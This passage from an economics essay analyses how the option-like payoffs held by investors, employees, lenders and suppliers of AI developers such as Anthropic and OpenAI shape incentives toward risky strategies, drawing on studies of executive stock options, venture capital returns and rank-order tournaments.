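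For its listing, Anthropic described two classes of common stock with a claim on its money, Class A and Class N, which have identical rights except for voting and conversion. Giving up their liquidation preference can't have cost investors much, since every reported valuation at the listing was above $965 billion. Since November 2026, Anthropic's common shares have been a nearly proportional claim on the company's value.

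OpenAI is still private, so any preferences its investors hold are still in force. After its reorganization in October 2025, OpenAI described its stock as conventional equity whose holders would share proportionally in any increase in value, but that description leaves open who would be paid first if the value fell. Suppose the $110 billion from OpenAI's February round has the standard preference. Those investors came in at a valuation of $840 billion, including their investment, so OpenAI's value would have to fall by a third from the $1.25 trillion reported in November before the preference mattered. A fall of that size is plausible for a company that burns cash as fast as OpenAI does. At that point, the preference would still cover only about 13% of the company's value.

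One claim on OpenAI is clearly an option. In the same reorganization, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, received a warrant that gives it additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

### Employees' options and shares

An employee with n stock options receives

n · max(S − K, 0)

where S is the share price and K is the exercise price, usually the value of a share on the day of the grant. The payoff is convex at K and straight on either side of it, so two employees of the same company can have very different incentives.

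Suppose a share is worth $83 and a plan would move it to $63 or $103 with even odds. An early employee with an exercise price of $1 would make $82 per option today and the same amount on average under the plan. A recent employee with an exercise price of $80 would make $3 today and $11.50 on average under the plan, nearly four times as much. Options at a company that has grown enormously mostly act like shares, because many of its employees have exercise prices far below the share price. If a company's value has stalled or slipped, more of its employees have exercise prices close to the share price, as the recent employee does here.

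Restricted shares, which employees keep if they stay long enough, pay n · S, which is a straight line in S. Private companies often add a second condition, that the company list or find a buyer. Until that happens, the payoff has a jump, because the shares are worth their full price if the condition is met in time and nothing if it isn't. Employees therefore have reason to favor a gamble that might bring about a listing when one looks unlikely, and to avoid surprises when one looks nearly certain. Anthropic's listing has removed this jump for its own staff.

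Anthropic has also created a class of stock that employees lose if they go to work for a rival (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). But this stock gives them votes and no money, so it doesn't change the shape of anyone's payoff.

### Carried interest

The managers of a venture fund typically keep 20% of its profits, called carried interest. If the fund's backers put in C and its holdings are eventually worth F, the managers receive

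0.2 · max(F − C, 0)

The venture fund managers' share of profits is a fifth of a call option on the whole fund. If the fund does badly, the managers can lose only the money they invested alongside their backers. Broughman and Wansley mention this profit share as one more reason for venture firms to push their companies toward risky strategies.

Suppose a fund raised $100 million, its managers receive 20% of any profit, and its holdings are worth exactly $100 million. The managers get nothing if they cash out. If they instead take an even chance of $200 million or nothing, they expect $10 million, and their backers' expected payout falls from $100 million to $90 million. Now suppose the holdings have grown to $400 million. The managers get $60 million if they cash out, and the same amount on average if they take an even chance of $300 million or $500 million, because their option now works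 like a 20% share of any further gain or loss.

A fund that bought into Anthropic early is probably in this second position. Iconiq's stake, for example, is worth more than four times what it paid. Its managers' carried interest can't explain much appetite for risk at Anthropic today, though it could have when the fund was new. Carried interest would better explain an appetite for risk at a fund that bought into a weaker developer at a high price. But that fund's managers also need investors to back their next fund, so they still have something to lose from failure even when their carried interest is already worthless.

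### Why an option can make its holder more careful

The analysis so far assumes that everyone cares only about average payoffs. People who hold most of their wealth in one company usually care about risk too, and an option affects them in two opposite ways. The convexity just described encourages them to take more risk. The second effect, which the economist Stephen Ross called magnification in 2004, makes a cautious person want less risk, because an option's value moves by a larger percentage than the share price does and so makes the holder's wealth more sensitive to the company's fortunes.

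An engineer with $1 million in savings might hold 100,000 options with an exercise price of $10. At a share price of $50, the options are worth $4 million if exercised, so the engineer's total wealth is $5 million. A bold plan would take the share price to $20 or $80 with even odds, leaving the engineer with $2 million or $8 million. The price stays above $10 either way, so convexity adds nothing. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the engineer, a common assumption in economics, the gamble is only as good as a certain $4 million, which is $1 million less than the engineer has without the plan.

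With half as many options, the engineer would have $3 million without the plan and either $1.5 million or $4.5 million with it, and the cost would be only about $400,000. Having more options makes this engineer more opposed to the plan.

But if the exercise price is $50, the same engineer will embrace the plan. The options would otherwise be worth nothing, leaving the engineer with $1 million in savings. With the plan, the engineer ends up with either that amount or $4 million.

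Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, solved a more general version of this problem. A risk-averse manager holds a call option on assets he controls, and can adjust their riskiness over time. Sometimes he chooses less volatility than he would if investing for himself, and giving him more options makes him reduce it further. But if the assets lose most of their value, he takes more and more risk, without limit as their value approaches zero. When the option expires, the assets are usually worth either much more or much less than its exercise price.

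*Managerial Incentives, Endogeneity, and Firm Value* (Nohel and Todd, 2004) describes a manager who chooses between a safe project that returns exactly what the company puts in and a risky one whose prospects only the manager can see. If the manager owns cash and shares, they require better odds the more risk-averse they are, and they pass up projects that shareholders would want. A manager who owns cash and options with an exercise price equal to today's share price always takes the risky project, however little of their wealth is in options, because the safe project would make the options worthless, as in the engineer's second case.

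These models predict that people at a developer far ahead will want to protect what they have, and that people whose options are worth little will want to gamble. They are less helpful for predicting what someone like an Anthropic founder with about $20 billion in stock will want, because losing half of it might matter enormously to that person or hardly at all.

### What happened when executives got more options, or fewer

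Economists can't tell from theory which effect is stronger, so they have looked at what chief executives do. Simple comparisons can mislead, because a board may grant options when it sees risky projects worth taking.

Sanders and Hambrick's *Swinging for the fences*, the best-known study of the simpler kind, found that companies whose chief executives had many stock options invested more and had more extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. According to BYU News, results were less lopsided where chief executives owned a lot of stock. These findings fit the theory that options encourage risk-taking, but they could also arise if boards of volatile companies prefer to pay in options.

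A change in American accounting rules provided a better test. Until December 2005, companies could usually grant options without reporting any expense. FAS 123R then made them report the options' full value as an expense. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, estimated that options then fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. The companies facing the largest accounting charges cut options most. Heavy research spending or strong growth prospects generally made no difference to the size of the cut, although such companies should have most wanted a bold chief executive. Although pay became much less convex, Hayes and colleagues found little sign that companies invested more cautiously, borrowed less or became less risky.

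Shue and Townsend (2017) objected in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* that this reform changed two things at once, because companies replaced the options with shares, which also affect a risk-averse manager's choices. Some of the new shares depended on meeting a performance target, which made the payoff convex again. The rule also changed for every company at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

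*The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* addresses this last problem by studying oil and gas companies. After the reform, companies that had paid their chief executives in options increased their hedging much more than companies that had not used options or had already been reporting their cost. So in at least one industry, taking options away seems to have made companies more careful.

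Shue and Townsend's own approach relies on the fact that boards often set an executive's option grants for about two years at a time. Some boards fix the dollar value of each year's grant, which then tends to jump when a new cycle begins. They predicted the date of the jump from the length of the previous cycle, so that a board renegotiating early could not distort the result. In the predicted years, the value of new grants grew by about 15% more than in other years. Other boards fix the number of options, so the grants become more valuable when share prices in the industry rise, while fixed-value grants do not. This difference gave Shue and Townsend a second comparison that did not depend on the first.

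They applied both to chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500 between 1992 and 2010. The two methods gave similar answers:

- A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%.
- Nearly half of that increase came from additional borrowing.
- Effects on investment were modest and could easily have been due to chance.
- The effect on volatility was three to five times larger when the new options were a large part of all the options the executive held.

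Volatility did not change significantly when a new cycle began with a smaller grant than before, so something else about the start of a cycle is less likely to have been responsible.

This is the strongest evidence of the group, and it supports the view that options make executives take more risk on balance. But the executives' only demonstrated response was to borrow more. Borrowing makes a company's shares more volatile without changing its products, so this is weak evidence about whether an AI company would release a model too early. The effect was about twice as large in finance and high technology, where managers have more ways to change a company's risk, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. Volatility and borrowing at large American companies also stayed roughly stable over the same period, so options can't have been the main influence on either.

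### Who now bears losses as lenders do

A lender's payoff is concave because it rises with the value of the borrower's assets up to the amount owed, then stays flat. Most people with this kind of exposure to an AI developer rent it chips or buildings, or lend to someone who does, rather than owning its bonds.

Broadcom, which makes chips, is a clear example. Under a contract that Rijo found among the exhibits to Anthropic's listing documents, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes pay 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" as defined in the contract. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter rather than paying it in cash, so a 9% note left outstanding for five years would grow by 56%. The $42 billion limit is nearly seven times Anthropic's debt around the time of its listing. If Anthropic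 fails, Broadcom could lose the rent and have to find another use for the chips.

Notes that the holder can exchange for shares are different because they pay either a fixed sum or a fraction of the company, whichever is worth more. Their payoff therefore has the same formula as non-participating preferred stock. Anthropic's accounts contain a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to notes of this kind becoming more valuable as its share price rose. He considers the notes effectively converted already, which would mean their holders now gain and lose with the share price as shareholders do.

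Google's funding could also encourage a gamble because, according to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of it depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets. A company slightly short of a target has a lot to gain from one very good quarter, and may lose little more from a terrible quarter than from a disappointing one.

Other suppliers carry risk through leases and long contracts. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, a dealer in private-company shares, mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that does not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet and that financiers were dividing among themselves in June 2026. It also cites a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice, according to the research firm PitchBook (2026), which estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic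 $3 billion to $5 billion. If Anthropic gave notice, SpaceX, which owns xAI, could count on only about $3.75 billion more in rent before it had to find another customer.

Meta's financing of a data center in Louisiana shows how such losses can reach bondholders. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the $27 billion project, and that Meta would rent it back. The first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost value, it may have to compensate the owners, but only up to a limit. Meta therefore has a valuable option to abandon the building if AI disappoints, and the owners and their lenders bear any loss beyond the limit.

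All these arrangements have a weakness that ordinary property lending has to a lesser degree. A landlord whose tenant goes bankrupt can usually find another. But if a leading AI developer failed because demand had collapsed, its rivals would need fewer chips and data centers too, and the collateral would lose value just when lenders needed it. (If the developer had simply lost to a rival, the rival might take over the lease.)

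None of this makes default likely soon. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But its computing commitments are several times larger than its cash, so its ability to meet them depends heavily on future revenue. OpenAI's finances look more strained. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. At the time, the company expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion.

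Lenders and suppliers who understand these risks can charge for them, which makes the developer pay in advance for the risks it takes. This doesn't work if they expect someone else to cover their losses.

### What an expected rescue would change

At a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to finance chips and data centers. She raised the possibility of a "backstop", a federal guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper and let companies borrow more against the same assets.

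Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her use of the word "backstop" had muddied the point. Altman said the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

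The indebted company from the discussion of risk-shifting shows why a guarantee matters. Lenders who foresaw its gamble paid only 45 for a promise of 60, which left the owner with 90 in total, less than the 100 from committing to the safe project. If the government guarantees the debt, lenders pay 60 whatever the owner does. The owner then has 60 in cash and shares worth 45, a total of 105, so the gamble is more profitable than the safe project even though everyone foresees it. Taxpayers bear an expected cost of 15.

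Even an uncertain, unofficial guarantee can make the gamble worthwhile for the owner. If lenders think there is a probability q that the government will repay them after a failure, they will pay 45 + 15q for the promise. With these numbers, the owner gets 90 + 15q from the gamble, which is more than 100 only if q is above two-thirds.

OpenAI's stated wishes therefore matter less than what its lenders believe a government would do in a crisis. Sacks's argument for letting a single developer fail is reasonable. It is less convincing if several fail together and bring down banks, insurers or pension funds, because governments have often rescued lenders after promising not to. Broadcom's 9% is some evidence that lenders are not yet counting on a rescue. A supplier sure that taxpayers would repay it could still ask for 9%, but a borrower with other offers would have little reason to agree.

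## Power-law returns and what venture investors ask of founders

Venture investors' reason for talking founders out of caution lies in how unequal their returns are.

### How a few companies dominate the average

Broughman and Wansley report data that Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared from an institution that invested in many venture funds. About 6% of the investments generated about 60% of the returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned about 20 times its cost, and the best in one of the most successful funds returned about 70 times. Yet those top funds had more money-losing investments than other funds.

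Economists often describe such lopsided results with a power-law distribution. If X is the multiple that an investment returns, and m is the smallest multiple the law covers, then

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly large returns become rare. If α is 3, returns above 100 times the investment are a thousand times rarer than returns above 10 times, so they barely affect the average. If α is 1.2, they are only about 16 times rarer, and since each pays roughly ten times as much, they raise the average substantially.

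The average is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1. At 1 or below, the formula has no finite average, and at 2 or below the variance is infinite. The share of all returns that comes from the best fraction p of investments is p^(1 − 1/α). For 6% of investments to produce 60% of returns, α has to be about 1.2. With an exponent of 3, the same 6% would produce only about 15%. (This is a rough illustration, because many startups return nothing and a power law can describe only the upper end of the range.)

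### Why a diversified investor accepts nineteen failures

Broughman and Wansley give the example of a fund that backs 20 startups, of which 19 fail and one returns 60 times the investment. If the fund put $5 million into each, it spent $100 million and got back $300 million, tripling its money before fees. Rescuing five of the failures, so that each returned its $5 million, would have added $25 million, whereas missing the one success would have cost the fund $300 million.

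Even so, an investor who spreads money widely and holds plain shares should care only about the average return. Suppose a company can choose between a cautious plan that is certain to double the investment and a bold one that has a 5% chance of returning 60 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. The bold plan returns three times the investment on average, so the investor should prefer it. If success returned only 30 times the investment, the average would fall to 1.5 times and the investor should prefer the cautious plan, although the bold one would still have far more variance.

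This investor benefits from variance only when it raises the average return. It often does, because the investor can't lose more than the amount invested. A plan with even odds of doubling or halving the investment returns 1.25 times the investment on average. A plan with even odds of multiplying it by ten or leaving a tenth of it returns 5.05 times, because the good outcome is better by eight times the investment and the bad one is worse by only 0.4 times. But a plan with even odds of doubling the investment or losing all of it returns only the original investment on average, so it is riskier than the first plan and less valuable.

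Venture investors gain more from uncertainty by paying in stages. Suppose a second round costs $10 million and buys shares that are equally likely to be worth $20 million or nothing. An investor who had to commit in advance would only break even on average. An investor who can wait until the value is known pays only if the shares are worth $20 million, and gains $5 million on average. The right to stop paying is a real option, and it would be worth nothing if the shares were certain to be worth $10 million.

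A single fund doesn't provide enough diversification for this to be safe. If a fund holds 20 companies, each with an independent 5% chance of the 60-fold success, it has a 36% chance of having no such success. A pension fund that invests in five such venture funds has less than a 1% chance that all five will have none.

### What investors offer cautious founders

Broughman and Wansley's argument goes from these facts about portfolios to a claim about how investors treat founders:

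1. Venture investors need outliers, and picking companies with great potential isn't enough if the founders then play safe. Scott Kupor of Andreessen Horowitz has said that "all we really care about is the at bats per home run".
2. A single failure does investors little harm, because their backers own many kinds of assets and the fund managers own pieces of many companies.
3. Founders, with most of their wealth in one company, have good reason to be cautious. A 2010 study by Hall and Woodward found that about three-quarters of founders receive nothing when the company is sold or wound up.
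4. Investors can't write a bold strategy into a contract, because nobody can describe it fully in advance, and they usually need the founder to carry it out.
5. They therefore offer early share sales and job security as part of an informal bargain, along with a soft landing if the company fails, such as a job with a company that takes over the team. No court would enforce these promises, so investors need a reputation for keeping them.

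In the article's worked example, a startup needs $20 million, half now and half later. After the first payment the founder chooses a strategy, and chance affects the outcome twice, once before the second payment and once after it. The cautious strategy makes the company worth between $12 million and $75 million, or $33 million on average. The bold one makes it worth nothing half the time and otherwise $50 million or $150 million, for an average of $50 million.

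The founder has no other wealth and is risk-averse, valuing money in proportion to the square root of the amount. The founder chooses the cautious strategy if the investor buys common stock. Participating preferred stock leaves the founder with nothing from a mediocre sale, so the founder chooses the bold strategy instead, but then bears a lot of risk. The table shows what three versions of the preferred-stock deal are worth to the founder, in millions of dollars. The cost of risk is how much the founder would give up to make the payout certain. The value of control is what the founder gets from running the company undisturbed.

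| Investor | Average payout | Cost of risk | Value of control | Total, allowing for rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One who monitors the founder and may replace them | 31.25 | 17.54 | 1 | 14.70 |
| One who leaves the founder in charge | 30 | 17.25 | 2 | 14.74 |
| The same, who also buys $2 million of the founder's shares if the first stage goes well | 30 | 14.79 | 2 | 17.20 |

The investor pays a fair price for the shares, so the early sale costs the investor nothing on average. The sale is still worth about $2.5 million to the founder, because it gives them some money when they would otherwise have none. An investor known for arranging such sales can therefore win deals without paying more for the company.

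Two of the assumptions matter a great deal for AI developers. The first is that the bold strategy is worth more on average than the cautious one, so the bargain makes the company more valuable. This differs from the risk-shifting in which indebted shareholders choose a project that wastes money, though outsiders may still bear risks without compensation. The second is that the founder starts with nothing. If the founder already had $100 million, the same early sale would be worth only about $160,000 to them.

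### Monitoring, competition or a taste for risk

In the older account, which William Sahlman set out in 1990 and Ronald Gilson brought to legal scholars in 2003, investors watch the founders, who know more about the company and might be lazy or spend the money on themselves. Large shareholdings give founders a reason to work hard. Paying in stages lets investors cut off a company that misses its targets, and board seats let them follow what the company is doing. Sahlman and Gilson also feared that founders' option-like stock would make them reckless, the opposite of Broughman and Wansley's concern, and expected investors to restrain them.

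Venture investors have given up much of their power over founders. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startup boards they controlled after the first large funding round (Series A) fell from 37.3% to 10.1%. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founding chief executives lost the job within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. Investors in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which stole billions from its customers, had not taken board seats.

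The most common explanation is competition among investors. With so much money available to the best startups, an investor who insists on oversight may lose the deal. But Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda, two of the scholars behind the monitoring account, asked why investors wouldn't keep the oversight and offer a higher price for the shares. Broughman and Wansley make a good case that job security and cash are cheaper ways to win over a cautious founder. A higher price leaves such a founder with a larger piece of a very risky company, and the founder values an extra dollar of that at much less than a dollar.

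That answer depends on competition too, and Broughman and Wansley accept that both explanations could be right. Another possibility is that cloud computing made startups cheaper to launch, so investors now make many small bets and watch each one less closely. Evidence that founders get these favors in return for boldness would distinguish the risk-seeking theory from the others, but it is scarce because the conversations are private. Zenefits, an insurance startup, is one suggestive case. Its chief executive, Parker Conrad, planned to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014, and a board member from Andreessen Horowitz told him to hire five times as many. Zenefits let people without licenses sell insurance until regulators investigated. Conrad sold $10 million of his shares in 2015, months before it came out that he had written software to help employees skip mandatory training. The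 board may not have known about the software when it approved the sale.

The court case over Trados, a translation software company, shows that venture investors may sell a company that is merely doing well. In late 2004 Trados made a record quarterly profit of $1.1 million, and its chief executive asked for $4 million to expand. The venture investors on the board weren't interested and arranged a sale for $60 million instead. Three managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the investors received the rest, and common shareholders got nothing. A partner at Sequoia, one of the venture firms involved, had already told colleagues that he wasn't spending much time on the investment. The judge found the process unfair but the price fair, because the common stock had no realistic prospect of becoming valuable. A founder who knows that investors behave like this has a reason to be bold even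 without any promise of a reward.

### Do riskier funds earn more?

To support the claim that riskier funds earn higher returns, Broughman and Wansley cite *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity* (Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013), which covers 1,040 venture funds started between 1980 and 2007. The study groups funds by idiosyncratic risk, meaning the swings in a fund's value that general stock market movements can't explain. After fees, investors in the 25% of funds with the most idiosyncratic risk earned 2.55% more per quarter than the funds' exposure to the market would predict, while investors in the 25% with the least earned 1.6% less. The gap remained when the researchers compared funds of similar size. Across all venture funds, the average excess return was about zero.

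Ewens and colleagues argue that riskier funds earn higher returns because they pay less for their stakes. A fund manager can oversee only a couple of dozen companies and has much of their own wealth in the fund, so they dislike risk and demand a bigger stake in a risky company for the same money. The manager's cut was fixed when the fund began, so most of the discount goes to the fund's backers. The higher returns therefore don't show that a fund can do better by pushing its companies to gamble. On their account, managers are also more cautious than Broughman and Wansley's argument suggests.

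Luck could also explain the result, because the study measures risk by how much a fund's value actually moved. A fund with one 60-fold success will show both a high return and large swings in value, even if its managers chose the same sort of companies as everyone else and were lucky. Dixon's observation that the best funds had more failures has the same problem, but less severely, since luck alone should not give a fund more failures. The evidence fits the idea that aiming for outliers raises returns, but doesn't establish it.

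### The case for encouraging these gambles

Society may want founders to take more risk than they would choose for themselves. When someone invents a better product, competitors copy it and prices fall, so customers get most of the benefit. According to NBER's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators in US businesses outside farming kept about 2.2% of the benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

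Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of creating $1 billion of benefits. Its expected benefit is $50 million, far more than its cost. But an innovator who can keep only 2.2% of the benefits expects $1.1 million and won't start. Limited liability, early share sales, and anything else that makes investors and founders bolder could make such projects more likely. Broughman and Wansley think the loss from would-be founders being too afraid of risk to start a company may be very large.

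The argument is weaker when a project can also do great harm. In the opening example, a 1% chance of an accident gave the public an expected loss of $500 million. If the developer expects a profit of $20 million and this is 2.2% of the total benefit, everyone else can expect to gain about $890 million, so the gamble is worthwhile for society. If the developer keeps 10% of the benefit, others gain only $180 million and the gamble isn't worthwhile. It also isn't worthwhile at 2.2% if the chance of an accident is 2%, because the expected loss rises to $1 billion. Nordhaus's average doesn't show which case applies to AI, because it measures how innovators and customers divided the gains from past technology, most of which carried no comparable danger.

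Rivals weaken the argument further. If another developer would release a similar model six months later, the public gains only six months of benefits from the gamble, while the added risk of an accident may be just as large. Some bold strategies also make money mainly by taking it from someone else. Broughman and Wansley describe startups that use investors' money to sell below cost, hoping to raise prices once their competitors give up.

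Investors may also already be spending enough on innovation. Nordhaus calculated what could have justified the roughly $6 trillion rise in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000. Under one set of assumptions that fit, those companies would keep 90% of the benefits they created, about 40 times the historical share. Investors who expect to keep that much are unlikely to take too little risk. Even where society gets too little innovation, a research subsidy could correct this without rewarding people for risking disaster.

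### How well this fits AI developers

The venture model best describes young companies whose shares might still multiply 60-fold, and the leading AI developers have outgrown it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. A 60-fold return from there would require a company worth about $51 trillion, roughly 29 times Anthropic's value after its first day on the stock market. Investors at these prices may still hope for a very large gain, but they can't treat the investment as one of twenty cheap bets.

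Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Venture funds provided much less, though Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Thrive Capital were among the 25 investors listed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also supply AI developers, so they can profit from them even if their shares in those developers do badly.

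One feature of the deal does resemble venture financing. Amazon made $35 billion of its $50 billion investment conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Like a startup's staged funding, this rewards the company for reaching a goal quickly, and a milestone reached by cutting corners might still count.

Amazon's other investments give it the opposite incentive. Besides its 14.6% of Anthropic, it owns 5% of OpenAI, according to a headline accompanying 李's *IPO前再套现*. If OpenAI took a gamble that moved $100 billion of value from Anthropic to itself, Amazon would gain $5 billion on its OpenAI stake and lose $14.6 billion on its Anthropic stake. An investor with stakes in several competitors wants the whole industry to grow and has little reason to fund a fight over who leads it. Venture funds with a stake in only one developer don't have this reason for restraint.

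A big success can also undo a fund's diversification. In the 20-company example, the fund ends with all its value in one company, and its managers might prefer protecting that value to gambling again. The fund's backers remain diversified but don't run it. Spreading money across several AI companies reduces risk less than it seems to, because a collapse in demand for AI would hurt all of them.

Venture investors have little left to offer Anthropic's founders in this bargain. The founders have already sold some of their stock, and no venture fund is large enough to threaten their jobs. If investors ever persuaded them to be bolder than they wanted, it was probably years ago, when the founders had less money and needed the next round.

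Employees are a better test, because many have had chances to sell. OpenAI staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026. The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026) reports that more than 600 people took part in the 2025 sale and that 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, which would be about a third of the total.

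These sales don't look much like rewards for bold strategy, since former employees, who no longer make any decisions at OpenAI, could sell too. Fortune (2025) gives a simpler reason for the 2025 sale: Meta was offering researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, and a chance to sell shares could help persuade people to stay.

Not everyone rushed to reduce their risk. OpenAI approved the sale of $10.3 billion of shares in 2025, but employees sold only about two-thirds of that, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). Anthropic's staff sale in early 2026 was also smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) suggests that some employees expected a better price after the listing. People who keep shares they could sell are either optimistic about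 the company or already rich enough not to worry, and neither group needs an investor to persuade it to take risks. The 75 who reached the limit, though, may well have wanted to sell more.

Cash from share sales could still affect what employees will accept. According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic staff had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026. An employee with $30 million in the bank can accept a gamble that might bankrupt the company, but can also afford to resign over a decision that seems dangerous. Resigning is much harder for a colleague whose whole fortune is still in unsold shares.

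## Why a winner-take-all prize rewards high-variance strategies

When the best product takes most of the market, even owners of plain shares can gain from a gamble, like those of the developer in the earlier example whose rival would score 60. Slightly narrowing a large gap earns a developer almost nothing, because nearly all the reward comes from finishing ahead, even by a little.

### Paying by rank

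Economists call a contest that pays by rank a tournament. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) used this model to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not suddenly tripled. They argue that the president's salary is a prize that mainly motivates people still hoping to win it.

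In their model, two workers each produce an output of μ + ε. Here μ is skill, which a worker builds up early in life at a cost of C(μ), and ε is luck. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, however close the result. Both workers invest in skill until

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0)

The left side of the equation is the cost of a little more skill. On the right, g(0) measures how likely the two workers' luck is to nearly cancel out, in which case a little more skill would decide the contest. Their effort depends on the gap between the prizes, not on the size of either one. If workers care only about their average earnings, the right gap produces the same effort as paying each of them for their own output.

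Luck weakens the incentive to work. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), so doubling σ halves the reward for extra skill. Lazear and Rosen assumed that workers can't choose σ. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let them choose it and found that they take excessive risk and make little effort. The formula suggests why, since extra effort hardly changes who wins when luck mostly decides the result. Hvide also found that a tournament could produce low risk and high effort if it gave the top prize to the most moderate output, but customers are unlikely to choose AI models that way.

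### A company that trails by 10 points

Suppose all customers choose the model with the highest score on some test, and a rival's model is certain to score R. If a company's own score follows a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation σ, its chance of winning is

P = N((m − R)/σ)

where N(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table compares a company that is 10 points behind on average with one that is 10 points ahead.

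| Company and course | Average lead over the rival | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trailing, cautious | −10 | 5 | 2.3% |
| Trailing, bold | −10 | 20 | 30.9% |
| Trailing, bold with a lower average | −14 | 20 | 24.2% |
| Leading, cautious | 10 | 5 | 97.7% |
| Leading, bold | 10 | 20 | 69.1% |
| Leading, bold with a higher average | 14 | 20 | 75.8% |

To win, the trailing company needs a result two standard deviations above its average on the cautious course, but only half a standard deviation above on the bold one. The bold course is still much better for the company if it lowers the average score by 4 points, and remains better until it lowers the average by 30. The leader does better with caution, because a bold course would have to raise its average by 30 points to give it the same chance of winning.

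If the winner will be worth $100 billion and the loser nothing, a plain 10% stake in the trailing company is worth about $230 million on the cautious course and about $2.4 billion on the bold one, even though the bold course has the lower average.

The same thing happens if the rival's score is uncertain. A company that scores x wins if the rival scores less than x, so its chance of winning rises with x along an S-shaped curve, which is convex below the rival's most likely score and concave above it. A plain share therefore resembles a call option when the company is behind and a loan when it is ahead. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* gives much the same advice for contests with fixed or uncertain targets, though in some of its cases an intermediate level of risk is best.

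In most markets, a good product that comes second still earns something. Such a market can still reward the bold course if first place is worth enough more than second. Suppose each point of the score brings in $1 billion whoever wins, and first place brings a bonus. The bold course with the lower average then costs the trailing company $4 billion in ordinary income but raises its chance of the bonus by about 22 percentage points, so it is worth taking if the bonus is more than about $18 billion.

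Trying an untested research method that will probably fail, but might produce a much better model, is close to the kind of gamble the theory describes. Skipping a safety test to release a model a month earlier fits the theory less well, because it improves a developer's expected position in the race and a leader may therefore want to do it too.

### Why companies can take too much research risk

Customers can benefit from these gambles because they get to use the better of the two models. In the example, the trailing company's cautious course raises the best available score by less than 0.1 points on average, because the company rarely wins. The bold course with the lower average score raises it by about 2.9 points.

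Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether companies nevertheless take more risk than society would want. In their model, two research teams work on the same problem, society uses only the better result, and the team that produced it collects its full value. In one example, a team's project is equally likely to produce any quality between 4 and 5. Its competitor can choose an identical project or one equally likely to produce any quality between 3 and 6. The table shows how the second choice changes each team's average winnings.

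| | Both projects yield 4 to 5 | One team switches to 3 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team that can switch | 2.33 | 2.61 |
| Other team | 2.33 | 2.28 |
| Society, which uses the better result | 4.67 | 4.89 |

Society gains 0.22 from the switch, but the team that switches gains 0.28, because it also takes 0.06 from its competitor. If the wider project cost an extra 0.25, the team would still choose it, and society would be worse off.

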